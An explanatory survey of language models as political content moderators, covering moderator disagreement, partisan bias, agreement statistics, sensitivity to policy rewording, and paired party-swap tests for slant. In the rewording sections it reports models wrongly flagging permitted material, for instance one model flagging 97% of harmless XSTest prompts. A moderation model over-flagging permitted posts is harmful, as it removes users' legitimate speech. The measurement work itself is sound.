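The one-in-seven figure is an uncertain measure of disagreement among human moderators. It includes corrections of crude filters, which inflates it, but it misses any disagreement over cases that no second moderator examined. In political subreddits, filters removed comments such as "I'm scrolling comments like an idiot" because of the word "idiot", and people rarely reversed these removals, perhaps because nobody had checked them.

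The researchers then tested six language models on 24,000 comments, half of them disputed. Each model received the comment and the subreddit's name, description and rules, and had to approve or remove the comment. The last action in the log served as the reference label. The score was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for removals and approvals, on which a coin toss gets about 0.5 when the two are equally common. The models scored 0.58 to 0.61 on comments that human moderators had handled without dispute, 0.56 to 0.60 on disputes involving a bot, and 0.39 to 0.52 on disputes between human moderators.

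The models did about as well as random guessing on the comments that people disagreed about. Their scores on the undisputed comments were also poor, which suggests a problem with the test. Almost 40% of the comments in the logs were there because moderators had acted on a whole conversation, and nobody could predict such a removal from one comment. The models, which included GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.3, are also well behind the current best.

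*The Gray Area* argues that better models may not be enough, because the text of a disputed comment gives little indication of how the dispute ended. That is plausible where the outcome depended on which moderator reviewed the comment last. But the moderators, unlike the models, could read the rest of the conversation, so giving the models the same context might narrow the gap between them.

### Moderators' politics

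Justin Huang, a marketing researcher at the University of Michigan, and two colleagues studied more than a hundred subreddits and found that moderators were more likely to remove comments whose politics opposed their own (Godfrey, 2024, *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*). Huang said in the interview that the bias was "not limited to any one side". According to Dataconomy (2024), the study covered more than 600 million comments. On a scale from 0 for staunch Republicans to 100 for staunch Democrats, the average user scored 58 and the average moderator 62.

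*Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) found a similar pattern in 2.8 million removed comments from 100 subreddits. Moderators removed views for or against Donald Trump depending on the subreddit. Some of these removals may be legitimate, since a forum for a candidate's supporters can reasonably exclude opponents. But a model trained on that forum's removals would learn its political preference along with its rules, and would moderate a general platform poorly.

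The bias may be concentrated among moderators who are most committed to a political cause. Nautilus' *The Anonymous Culture Cops of the Internet* describes an experiment in which people decided which comments to delete. Participants whose identity was closely tied to a political cause deleted almost 30% of the comments that conflicted with their views and about 16% of those that matched them. Participants with a weaker attachment deleted about 20% of both.

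People who label posts for research also differ by party. In *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), a study of comments on LGBTQ+ news, Democrats and independents agreed with each other more than either group agreed with Republicans, although all three groups had the same guidelines. Language models matched the Republicans' labels less well than the other groups'. Knowing who wrote a statement can also affect how people label it. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) cites an experiment by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer in which human coders used party names as a shortcut when judging political statements.

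Disagreement about facts explains only part of these differences. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, surveyed 1,120 American Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2021. Each person saw two political headlines, one that suited their own party and one the other, and learned that fact-checkers had established that both were false. The researchers then asked whether the platform should remove each one.

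The probability of supporting removal of a false headline was 0.69 for Democrats and 0.34 for Republicans. Republicans were also more than twice as likely to call removal censorship, at 0.65 against 0.29. Some people believed the headlines, rating about a fifth of them accurate, so the researchers repeated the analysis with only those who agreed that a headline was false. Democrats were still nearly twice as likely to want it removed.

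Appel and colleagues call this a preference gap, in which the parties differ over whether platforms should remove falsehoods at all. They distinguish it from party promotion, which is leaving a falsehood up because it helps one's own side. They found no party promotion among Republicans, who were equally likely to remove headlines that helped their party and headlines that hurt it. They found some among Democrats, who wanted to remove 75% of the headlines that hurt their party and 64% of those that helped it.

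These participants were members of the public who were asked what a platform should do, not whether a post broke a written rule. Two moderators with opposite preferences could both follow the rule "remove headlines that fact-checkers have rated false". Preferences can affect decisions more when the rule is open to interpretation, as with the word "subhuman" in the invented rule. Preferences may also change over time. Appel and colleagues cite a study from about fifteen years earlier in which Democrats were the stronger defenders of free speech.

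### Models and moderators on Bluesky

A more favourable result for models comes from Bluesky, whose official moderation service publishes its labels. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 3,306 text-only English posts. Three were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and could run on one consumer graphics card. The other four were GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

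Three tests covered posts that Bluesky's moderators had labelled rude, intolerant or threatening, one test per label, and each also included unlabelled posts. The models received the moderation service's one-sentence definition of the label and answered yes or no. "Intolerance", for example, meant "discrimination against protected groups". This is the simplest form of policy-as-prompt because it leaves out the exceptions and conflicts of a full policy.

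Across the three tests, the models gave the same answer as Bluesky's moderation service for 84% to 98% of posts. The rudeness test used 520 posts that the service had called rude and 786 random posts without a label, and two of the researchers also labelled these themselves. Pairs of human raters, counting the service as one rater, agreed on 83% to 92% of posts, while the models agreed with the service on 84% to 91%. On this test, a model therefore agreed with the moderators about as often as another person would.

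The result counts in favour of models, but it concerns rudeness in general. Chou and colleagues did not separate political posts or report a comparable human baseline for intolerance and threats, which are closer to political disputes than rudeness is. In addition, two of the three human raters were researchers, not trained moderators.

Agreement can be divided into sensitivity, or recall, which is the share of violations a model catches, and specificity, which is the share of permitted posts it leaves alone. Across all three tests, the open-weight models had a sensitivity of 81% to 97% and a specificity of 91% to 100%. The other models had a sensitivity of 72% to 98% and a specificity of 93% to 99%.

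The kinds of errors the models made depended on the rule. On posts where all the human raters agreed, the models caught 95% to 98% of the rude ones and correctly passed 91% to 96% of the rest. For intolerance and threats, they passed 98% to 100% of permitted posts, but most models missed substantially more violations than they did for rudeness. The paper's abstract mistakenly reports the reverse. A platform that used one of these models for all three rules would therefore be stricter about rudeness than about threats.

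The scores for GPT-5, GPT-4o and Grok 4 partly reflect a filter in Microsoft's Azure, the service through which Chou and colleagues ran these models. The filter blocked between 130 and 324 posts per model in each test, and the researchers counted every block as a "yes" from the model. This raises sensitivity if the blocked posts were violations and lowers specificity if they were not.

### What raw agreement leaves out

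Two in five posts in the rudeness test were labeled "rude", a far higher share than on a live platform. In the test, a model with a sensitivity and a specificity of 95% would flag 494 of the 520 rude posts and 39 of the 786 others, so about 7% of its flags would be wrong. If only 100 of every 10,000 posts were rude, the same model would catch 95 of them and wrongly flag 495 others, so 84% of its flags would be wrong. Its raw agreement with the moderators would be 95% in both cases.

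Raw agreement can also hide which kind of error a system makes. Majumdar and colleagues compared Bluesky's moderation service with language models on a random sample of posts, using their own labels as the reference. They covered every kind of harm, including pornography and graphic violence. The service was right about everything it flagged but caught only 12% of the unsafe posts. Google's Gemini 3.5, given the full policy, caught 67%, and 55% of its flags were right. Applied to 1,000 posts of which 27 are unsafe, those rates work out as follows:

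| | Bluesky's service | Gemini 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe posts missed | 24 | 9 |
| Safe posts flagged | 0 | 15 |
| Raw agreement with the labels | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.21 | 0.59 |

Two systems have the same raw agreement with human moderators but different kappas, because kappa removes the agreement expected by chance. A user who cares most about wrongful removals might still prefer the system with the lower kappa, because it removed no posts wrongly.

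### Kappa for political posts

Few studies report kappa separately for political posts. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark has no labels from expert moderators, and say such labels would be particularly useful for political content. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) does report kappa for political posts. Its dataset is nearly 100,000 posts from X that mentioned the 2024 US election. Thirty-four crowd workers labelled a random 1,000 of them, with three workers per post, and six language models used the same definitions.

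Pairs of workers agreed about whether a post was hate speech 91% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.32. For satire, they agreed 92% of the time with a kappa of 0.16. Both labels were rare, so most of the agreement consisted of two people saying no. The kappas for three of the study's categories were:

| Category | Between two people | Between a model and the human majority | Between two models |
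|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 0.43 | 0.56–0.62 | 0.75 |
| Hate speech | 0.32 | 0.28–0.46 | 0.62 |
| Speculation | 0.21 | 0.26–0.37 | 0.58 |

The agreement figures among people and among models are averages over many pairs. The models agreed with each other much more than people did, as one would expect from systems trained on similar text, but their agreement with people on hate speech was still low.

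The table compares models with the majority answer of three workers, but compares workers with each other, so it doesn't show that models match people better than people match each other. A majority is more consistent than a single worker because it reduces the effect of careless answers. A fair test would compare both the model and each worker with the majority of the other workers. The categories also describe posts but don't indicate whether to remove them, and the "hate speech" category was broader than most platforms' rules because it included false statements that damage someone's reputation.

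The workers' politics had small effects. Those further to the right were somewhat more likely to label a post hate speech, with a correlation of about 0.14. Appel and colleagues found opposition to removing posts among Republicans, but such opposition evidently doesn't necessarily make people less likely to call a post hateful. Only three of the 34 workers were Republicans, though, which is too few to say much about Republicans in general.

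### A comparison outside politics

Agreement varies just as much from rule to rule when the subject is unrelated to political parties. Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues (2026), in *PAM*, trained small filters to check chatbots' answers against particular policies. Language models write examples of compliance and violation for each policy, and a two-billion-parameter model learns from them. The finished filter does not read the policy text, so the method is closer to older classifiers than to policy-as-prompt.

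Three expert raters scored each answer from 1 for a severe violation to 5 for full compliance. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for none, but suits graded scores. The filter's average agreement with the raters was 0.624, against 0.630 among the raters. That near-tie conceals large differences:

| Policy | Among human raters | Filter and average rater |
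|---|---|---|
| Content for under-13s | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Respect for vegan diets | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Regional cultural alignment | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Limits on medical advice | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The filter did worst on cultural alignment, which covers religious and geopolitical subjects and is the policy most like a political one. Its score was more than two points away from the average rater's on 10.3% of the cultural examples, compared with 0.8% of the vegan ones. Fatehkia and colleagues report that many of its large errors were on examples that had also divided the raters. Human disagreement cannot fully explain the result, however, because the raters agreed more about culture than about content for children. The filter's overall average is close to human performance, so a platform that looked only at that average would overestimate how well the filter applies the most sensitive policy.

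### When moderators divide evenly

Most of these studies reduce several people's judgements to one reference label, usually by majority vote. That works when nearly everyone agrees. If a share $q$ of all qualified moderators would remove a post, and three of them chosen at random vote on it, the chance that the panel votes for removal is

$$M = 3q^2 - 2q^3,$$

and the chance that two separate panels reach different labels is $2M(1-M)$.

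| Moderators who would remove the post | Panels that vote to remove it | Pairs of panels that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 5% |
| 75% | 84% | 26% |
| 60% | 65% | 46% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

If 60% of moderators would remove "Republicans are a cancer on this country", a model that always gave the answer most moderators would give would match a panel's label only 65% of the time. If moderators were evenly split, no model would match the label more than half the time on average. A low score on such posts is therefore weak evidence against a model, and a small difference between two models may come from the choice of raters.

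More raters would make the label more consistent but wouldn't increase the share of moderators who agree with it. If 60% of moderators would remove a post, a panel of 101 would vote to remove it about 98% of the time, and two in five moderators would still disagree with removing it.

The panel's politics can also determine the label. Suppose raters voted independently, at the removal rates Appel and colleagues found for false headlines. By majority vote, a panel of three Democrats would remove about 77% of the headlines, and a panel of three Republicans about 27%. Majority voting would widen the 35-point gap between individual Democrats and Republicans to 50 points between panels. In a large group split equally between the parties, about 52% would favour removal, which looks like general uncertainty but is mostly a division between the parties.

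Majumdar and colleagues found a similar drop in agreement on difficult posts. Their annotators' kappa was 0.81 when they labelled the whole benchmark, but 0.27 when they judged which of two models had made the better decision on posts where the models disagreed. The figures are not strictly comparable because the questions were different, but the second is closer to what a platform faces with a contested post.

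### Predicting the spread of judgements

A model can instead predict what share of moderators would remove a post. If 60% would, a prediction of 100% is 40 points off, even though it matches the majority's decision. A platform could then let the model decide the posts on which it expects nearly all moderators to agree, and send the rest to people.

One way to predict how annotators will split is to ask a model the same question many times. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) includes a prompt that asks a model how most human annotators would label a post for hate speech. The share of "yes" answers over repeated runs is used to estimate the split. This assumes that a model's answers vary on the same posts that divide people. If the model gives the same answer every time, the method predicts unanimity even when people are divided.

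Lee, An and Thorne found in 2023 that models trained to follow instructions failed to capture human disagreement, according to *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024). In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), Zhang and Çöltekin trained models to predict how much people's ratings of offensive and hateful posts would vary, based on the posts' text. Predicting the variance directly worked about as well as first predicting the full distribution of ratings. The predicted and actual variance had a moderate positive correlation.

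Variance alone does not show how raters disagree. Ratings of 2, 3, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale suggest mild uncertainty, while 1, 1, 5 and 5 suggest two opposing camps. Zhang and Çöltekin therefore devised an Opposition Index to measure how far raters hold opposing views of the same item. Items with high opposition were harder for models to predict, and the models often underestimated how divided people were. If political posts tend to split people into camps, a platform that relied on such predictions would send too few of those posts to human reviewers.

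A model could also learn who disagrees with whom. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) proposes adjusting a model's output to match a particular annotator's ideological perspective, and tests this on political tweets. The method could show a platform that a post divides people by party, which a single percentage would hide. The platform would still have to choose whose reading of the rule to apply, because it has to keep or remove the post for everyone.

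## Whether rewording the policy changes the decision

A platform that uses policy-as-prompt can get different labels for the same post from the same model by wording the rule differently. This differs from disagreement between moderators, who have read the same rule. Staff may rewrite a prompt to shorten it, tidy its layout or fit it into new software without intending to change what users may post.

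### Harmless edits and changes of meaning

A changed label counts against the model only if the edit left the rule's meaning alone. The invented rule bans describing people as subhuman but allows criticism of parties and officials, however harsh. Some edits to it are harmless and others are not:

| Edit | Does the meaning change? | Proper effect on "Republicans are a cancer" |
|---|---|---|
| "Remove posts" becomes "take down posts" | No | None |
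| The two sentences become a bulleted list | No | None |
| "Parties" becomes "political organisations" | Slightly | Perhaps a shift towards removal, because the exemption now fits an institution better than its voters |
| "However harsh" disappears | Yes | A shift towards removal |
| "Parties" becomes "parties and their supporters" | Yes | A shift towards keeping the post |

Replacing "parties" with "political organisations" doesn't change the answer on a clear post such as "Republicans are subhuman", but it may reasonably change the answer on the cancer post, because careful readers disagree about whether "Republicans" means the voters or the institution. A tester who checked only clear posts would miss this difference. A changed answer on a contested post can therefore come from an ambiguity in the policy as well as from an unstable model. Weng and colleagues allow for this by scoring rewrites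 certified as equivalent separately from near-equivalent ones.

Small edits that change a policy's meaning need their own test. *CoPE* trains a model on contradictory examples, with roughly 15 to 25 versions of each original policy, which makes the model attend to such edits. A platform would still have to check how the model responds to edits that leave the meaning unchanged.

### Equal scores, different decisions

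Palla and colleagues at Spotify tested mostly harmless edits to a content policy, using 2,115 playlist requests that users had typed on a music platform. The platform's moderators had labelled each request as permitted or as breaking a particular rule. The reported results cover six labels, including hate, self-harm and sexual content. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, labelled the requests under several versions of the policy that contained similar information. One version had different punctuation, one used bullet points and sections, one was concise, one was wordy, and one was in a style meant for human annotators.

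Accuracy was highest with the structured version of the policy and lowest with the wordy one. Length alone does not explain the difference, because in another test accuracy rose on average as the team added facts and examples to the policy, although some categories gained more than others. Accuracy also varied when the team supplied the policy in a structured data format (XML, YAML or JSON) instead of plain text.

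The repunctuated and concise versions scored 0.7890 and 0.7897, averaged over five runs. Chance could easily produce a difference this small, which is less than one request in a thousand. Yet the two versions gave different labels to some of the same requests. An engineer who compared only the scores would miss these differences, which matter to the users who made the requests.

Palla and colleagues tested playlist requests, not political posts, and used GPT-4o-mini, which is far behind current models. They also don't report how often rewording the policy changed the decision, so the size of the effect is unknown, though it is possible to calculate limits on it.

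The playlist result is an example of predictive multiplicity. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, define the term formally by taking a baseline classifier and every rival whose error rate is at most a small margin higher. If any of those rivals gives a different answer from the baseline on even one training example, the problem has predictive multiplicity. They also prove a limit on how much such classifiers can disagree, and the reasoning behind a limit of this kind is short. Suppose system A is wrong on a share $e_A$ of posts, system B is wrong on a share $e_B$, and both are wrong on a share $s$. When there are only two labels, the systems disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong:

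$$\text{disagreement} = (e_A - s) + (e_B - s) = e_A + e_B - 2s.$$

Suppose two systems are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 posts, an error rate of 10%. If they are wrong on the same 100 posts, they never disagree. If their errors do not overlap, $s$ is zero and they disagree on 200 posts, or 20%. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on 18%.

The two playlist policies each led to errors on about 21% of requests. Their labels could therefore have differed on almost none of the requests or on as many as 42%, and the accuracy scores would look the same. (The upper limit also holds with six labels, because two systems cannot disagree about a request that both label correctly.)

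Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, found predictive multiplicity "rampant" among language models used to classify toxic text. The models' classifications differed because of choices made during training, even ones as trivial as the random seed. When a model is given the policy as a prompt, editing the prompt can have the same effect without retraining, so decisions can change whenever somebody tidies the policy's wording.

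### When errors change direction

Flips do more damage when most of them go the same way, because the platform then becomes stricter or more lenient without having decided to. *Safety-Flag* tested for this in two ways, by rewording the instruction and by swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". Four open models each labelled three sets of about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful. The XSTest set contains dangerous chatbot prompts and harmless ones that sound dangerous. The Ethics set describes everyday actions, some of them immoral, and the WildGuard set includes attempts to trick a chatbot.

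With four models and three sets, there were 12 combinations. Rewording the instruction reversed the main direction of error in one of them, and swapping the letters reversed it in four:

| Model and test | Edit | Permitted items wrongly flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, XSTest | Reworded | 9% → 14% | 16% → 4% |
| OLMo-2-7B, Ethics | Letters swapped | 3% → 73% | 80% → 2% |
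| OLMo-2-7B, WildGuard | Letters swapped | 5% → 31% | 33% → 9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Ethics | Letters swapped | 26% → 4% | 6% → 46% |
| Gemma-2-9B, WildGuard | Letters swapped | 25% → 6% | 12% → 30% |

Gemma went from over-flagging to under-flagging, and OLMo went the other way. The letters carry no meaning, so a different reading of the policy can't justify these changes.

Counting only reversals understates the effect of rewording. Llama-3.1-8B over-flagged under both versions of the instruction, but its rate of wrongful flags on XSTest fell from 97% to 49%. By contrast, none of Qwen2.5-7B's error rates moved by more than four percentage points. All four models have only seven to nine billion parameters, and the instruction they received was much simpler than a platform's policy.

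Weng and colleagues studied models that judge AI agents, including one considerably larger model, and measured how often individual decisions flipped. Equivalent rewrites of the policy produced an excess flip rate of 3.5% to 7.6% in the three models with a statistically significant effect. A version of Google's Gemini Flash had the highest rate. At that rate, a harmless edit to a content policy would change the labels of about 76 posts in every 1,000.

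That figure leaves out 153 pairs of verdicts in which Gemini's answer under the rewritten policy was too malformed for software to read. Counting each of those as a flip raises the rate from 7.6% to 26.6%. If a platform leaves a post up by default when the answer is unreadable, a rewrite that produces more unreadable answers makes enforcement more lenient.

### Tests on newer models

In tests outside moderation, later models seem to handle simple rewording better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) scored models on whether they stayed correct when researchers altered their prompts, with 1 as the best score. On changes to wording, format and input quality that kept the meaning, two models from 2025 scored well, OpenAI's o4-mini at least 0.96 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at least 0.91. Conflicting instructions were harder, and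 the study's four models scored between 0.56 and 0.87. The two sentences of the invented rule can conflict in the same way.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), which examines how models choose between risky options, reports that OpenAI's models mostly became more stable under prompt changes over successive generations up to GPT-5.6. The largest GPT-5.6 model was almost perfectly stable except when the required answer format changed. This exception resembles the swapped letters in *Safety-Flag*, although the effect was much smaller than in OLMo.

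Prompt format can still have a large effect on a recent model. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 could identify contract clauses that contained a promise not to sue. With a standard prompt that included worked examples, the model answered "yes" for 304 of 308 clauses, though only about half contained one. With a simpler prompt, it answered "yes" 45.5% of the time. A moderation model with the same fault would flag nearly everything, and the platform might mistakenly blame the policy or the model instead of the prompt's format.

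None of these three studies used a content policy or political posts. A direct test would have a current model apply several equivalent versions of a platform's rule to the same political posts, run each version more than once, and report how much more often decisions change between versions than between runs of the same version.

### Two readings of the same policy

Majumdar and colleagues gave recent models different amounts of Bluesky's policy, from 242 words of label definitions to the full 3,014 words, which add the reasons for the rules and the details of what each one covers. The longer versions roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Because these versions add information, they do more than reword the policy, and some of the changed decisions were improvements.

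Google's Gemma 4 made the same decision to flag or not at every level of policy detail for 95% of random posts, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 did so for 96%. Nearly all random posts are obviously permitted, so this high agreement is weak evidence of stability. In a sample of 1,000, each model changed its decision on about 40 to 50 posts, while human annotators considered only 27 unsafe.

The researchers also looked at which rules the models cited, using posts that Bluesky's moderation service had already labelled. Of the policy's 177 rules, 40% were never cited by either Gemma or Qwen. When the two models gave a post the same label, they cited rules with similar frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.82 (1 would mean that both ranked the rules in the same order). When their labels differed, the correlation fell to 0.58. When Gemma labelled a post rude and Qwen labelled it safe, Gemma more often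 cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions.

In one published example, a political post attacks a government and includes the words "Kill it with fire!" Gemma treated this as hyperbole about an institution and kept the post, citing the policy's protection for harsh political criticism. Qwen labelled it a threat and cited the ban on inciting violence. The invented rule could lead to the same split, because one model could rely on the sentence about subhuman descriptions and another on the sentence about criticism of parties.

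The citations are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers asked for them after each model had given its label, and the model may have produced them to justify that label. Even so, the two researchers who compared the models' decisions had trouble choosing between them, and their agreement was low (kappa = 0.27). On posts that one model called rude and the other safe, the researchers agreed 40% of the time.

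When two readings have this much support, nobody can call either label simply an error. The platform would do better to use such posts to find where its policy needs clarifying.

### What added definitions change

Adding a sentence to a policy helps only if the model uses it to tell posts apart. Chance and Chang (2026) tested this in *Policy Over Purpose* with reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. Each of their 300 posts contained one of three slurs and had been labelled by at least five annotators from the relevant community. The systems had to classify each use as reclaimed or derogatory, first with a bare description of the task and then with explicit definitions of both uses.

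Two of the eight systems had outputs that no prompt could adjust. The definitions raised F1 by 0.11 to 0.27 for four of the other six and lowered it for two. For Llama 3 and WildChat, most of the changed labels went from right to wrong.

Some of the improvement came from the model becoming more lenient overall, rather than from better judgement. Google's ShieldGemma gives a probability that a text breaks a stated policy. When the researchers added a sentence saying that reclaimed language was not a violation, the average probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The model had been flagging too many reclaimed uses, so flagging less of everything raised its F1 from 0.45 to 0.64. Similarly, a platform that added "figures of speech do not count" to the invented rule to protect the cancer posts might find that its model had also become more lenient towards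 "Republicans are subhuman".

The explanations changed more consistently than the labels. Models repeated the vocabulary of the new definitions whichever label they chose. "Reclamatory", a word from the longer prompt, became the most distinctive term in explanations of why one of the slurs was derogatory. A moderator reading those explanations might think the model had applied the definitions when it had only repeated their wording.

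This audit used a small sample of 300 posts, and its general-purpose models include GPT-4o and Llama 3, both from 2024. Newer models may use definitions better, but a platform can find out only by checking whether rewording the policy changes the labels of the posts it should affect and no others.

### Drafting, examples and voting

The easiest remedy is to draft the policy carefully. In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) draw on their experience at OpenAI and Facebook to advise platforms on writing policies for models. They recommend using headings, lists and bold type for key terms, defining every important concept, and replacing one broad ban with narrow categories. They also advise listing what each category excludes before what it includes. Their sample hate speech policy lists political party as a characteristic it does not protect,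 because a model may otherwise protect groups the writers did not intend to cover.

The advice dates from the GPT-4 period and comes without measurements, although the structured policy also did best in the playlist experiment. Willner and Chakrabarti compare categories to a series of sieves and suggest deliberately using the models' sensitivity to order, by moving an important category up the document to bias the model towards it. The invented rule means the same to a human reader whichever of its sentences comes first, but if putting the permission first makes a model more lenient, a platform should treat sentence order as part of its policy and record any change to it.

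Willner and Chakrabarti admit that policies written this way can be tiresome for people to read. A platform may therefore keep one version for users and another for the model, and it would have to test whether the two produce the same decisions.

Worked examples can show a model where a boundary lies, but the choice of examples affects the result. Majumdar and colleagues replaced most of the written policy with ten past decisions for each label. With typical examples of each label, Gemini 3.5 did about as well on random posts as with the full policy (F1 of 0.59 versus 0.60). When the researchers instead chose the past decisions most similar to each new post, the average rate of wrongful flags across ten models rose from 13.6% to 28.7%, and many of the extra flags were for rudeness.

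Gemma gave 82.4% of the posts that Bluesky had already moderated the same label under the full policy as under typical examples. It labeled 27 posts safe under the policy but unsafe under the examples, and the human labels matched the policy-based decision for 22 of them. The posts whose labels differed included comments on politics and gender identity. Gemma was also about 6.5 times slower with the examples. This experiment does not rule out adding a few borderline examples to a full policy, which is closer to what OpenAI recommends for gpt-oss-safeguard.

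A platform could also run several wordings and take the majority label. Palla and colleagues did not test voting, and its likely benefit depends on the post. If 90% of reasonable wordings lead a model to keep a post, a single wording chosen at random gives the minority answer 10% of the time, and a majority of five gives it about 1% of the time. If only 60% of wordings lead the model to keep the post, voting reduces the minority answer only from 40% to 32%, and it takes five runs instead of one. Voting therefore makes labels much less dependent on wording for clear posts than for contested ones. A three-to-two split on a contested post is more useful as a reason to send the post to a person than as a decision. A unanimous vote can still be wrong if every wording leaves out the same qualification.

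### Deciding by precedent

The system in *Case as Judge* bases its decisions on similar past cases instead of the policy's text. Its developers work at Xiaohongshu (RedNote), a Chinese social media platform. One model picks out the sentences in a post that might matter and summarises the post's claim, topic and style. Software then uses the result to find the 16 closest cases in a library of 40,000. If none is similar enough to count towards the label, a person decides.

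The developers tested the system on posts about hostility between men and women, a topic closer to political speech than those in most moderation tests. The full dataset has 50,000 posts at four levels of risk, and revising the policy changed the correct labels of 10,000 of them. Averaged over the four levels, the system's precision and recall were about 84% before the revision and 83% after it, once staff had updated the library. A Qwen 3.5 model given the policy in its prompt, without examples, scored about 50% before the revision and 46% after it.

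Most of that gap probably has little to do with wording. The precedent system had tens of thousands of labelled cases, including labels corrected after the policy revision, while the prompted model had none. The prompted model lost only about four points when the policy changed, and it needed no relabelling.

When the developers ran the system five times, it found the same five closest cases for every post. When GPT-6.1 Sol replaced the specialised model that wrote the summaries, at least one of those five cases changed for 7.6% of unsafe posts and 11.6% of safe ones.

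The system does not read the rule when it decides, so rewording the rule cannot change its decision. The wording does matter when moderators label the library of cases. If the substance of the rule changed, the old label of any case they failed to relabel would still count toward new decisions.

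## Whether the same words are judged alike when the political side changes

A test for political slant changes the party a post is about while keeping the rule fixed, whereas a rewording test edits only the rule. For example, a model might judge "Republicans are a cancer on this country" and the same sentence about Democrats. The slant test needs no reference labels, but passing it does not guarantee equal outcomes for the two sides.

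### Counting the pairs that split

Suppose a tester writes 1,000 pairs, each built on a different insult or complaint, and a model labels all 2,000 posts under the invented rule:

| | Removes the post about Democrats | Keeps the post about Democrats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the post about Republicans | 300 | 40 | 340 |
| Keeps the post about Republicans | 20 | 640 | 660 |
| Total | 320 | 680 | 1,000 |

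The twins got different labels in 60 pairs, a flip rate of 6%. The other 940 pairs say nothing about direction, so the question is how the 60 divide. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no data, measures how surprising the division would be if each of those 60 pairs were equally likely to go either way. If the model removed only the Republican post in $b$ pairs and only the Democratic post in $c$ pairs, the statistic is

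$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(40-20)^2}{40+20} \approx 6.67.$$

Chance alone would produce a value this large only about 1% of the time (p ≈ 0.01), so the model probably treats the parties differently. If the 60 pairs had split 30 and 30, the statistic would be zero and the flips would look like noise. The flip rate is 6% in both cases, so a tester who reports only that rate cannot show whether the model is erratic or favors one party.

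The statistic does not measure the size of the slant. The model removed 34% of the posts about Republicans and 32% of the posts about Democrats, a gap of two percentage points. A small test can miss a gap of that size. With 100 pairs and a split of four and two, the proportions are the same, but the statistic falls to 0.67 and the result could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.41).

An even split can result from two slants that cancel out. A model might be harsher on attacks against Republicans when the subject is immigration, and harsher on attacks against Democrats when it is abortion. Testers can check for this by choosing the subjects in advance and counting the results for each one separately. They also need independent pairs. If all 20 of the extra flips in the table came from variations on the word "cancer", they would show only one quirk, and the p-value would make the evidence of a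 political slant look stronger than it is.

Labels can also hide a difference in the underlying scores. If a model gives the Republican post a 0.72 probability of violating the policy and the Democratic post 0.66, a platform with a threshold of 0.5 removes both, while one with a threshold of 0.7 removes only the Republican post. Recording the scores as well as the labels would reveal the gap before anyone changed the threshold.

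The model in the table removes attacks on Republicans slightly more often. This protects Republicans from insults but restricts the people who criticise them, so both parties could cite the table as evidence of bias against them.

### When a swap is unfair

Changing the party named in a post can change which label is correct. Under a rule against false claims, "Republicans control the White House" and "Democrats control the White House" deserve different labels in 2026, because only the first is true. Whether a post is a threat can also depend on events. If a gunman has just wounded a Republican candidate, "someone should finish the job" is a call for murder beneath that candidate's photograph, but may mean very little beneath a photograph of an unharmed Democrat. A model that gave both posts in either pair the same label would be ignoring relevant facts.

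The cancer posts avoid this problem because the invented rule depends on how a post describes people, and both posts describe them the same way. Other political language has no exact equivalent on the other side. "MAGA" is a name that members of a movement use for themselves, so a tester who swapped it for "woke" would be comparing a movement with a loose label that few people now claim.

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, asked ten models about disputed issues in the United States, Britain and Australia, wording each policy question in two ways, for example with "undocumented migrants" and with "illegal immigrants". The change reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for seven open-weight models and 4.2% for three closed ones. The researchers acknowledge that such terms are not strictly equivalent, because a label can imply a claim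 of its own. Some of the reversals may therefore be reasonable responses to a different question.

A tester can drop the pairs that critics from either party consider unequal. The test should also include a version that names no party, such as "Politicians are a cancer on this country". If a model removes the post about Republicans but keeps the one about Democrats, its decision on the neutral version helps show whether it was unusually strict about the first or unusually lenient about the second.

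### Tests on models with no assigned politics

There is little direct evidence on this question. Researchers have rarely asked a model with no assigned political role to apply a written policy to posts that differ only in the party named. The closest published tests use older systems or a different task.

Rozado (2023) came close to the basic design in *Danger in the Machine*. He attached negative adjectives to the names of many groups and ran the sentences through OpenAI's moderation system as it stood in January 2023. The Manhattan Institute, the conservative US think tank that published the report, describes the system as a GPT-family model trained to detect breaches of OpenAI's own content policy. The system could classify the same comment as hateful when it was about one group and acceptable when it was about another. According to passages quoted by TechStory, it was more permissive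 of negative comments about conservatives and Republicans than about liberals and Democrats.

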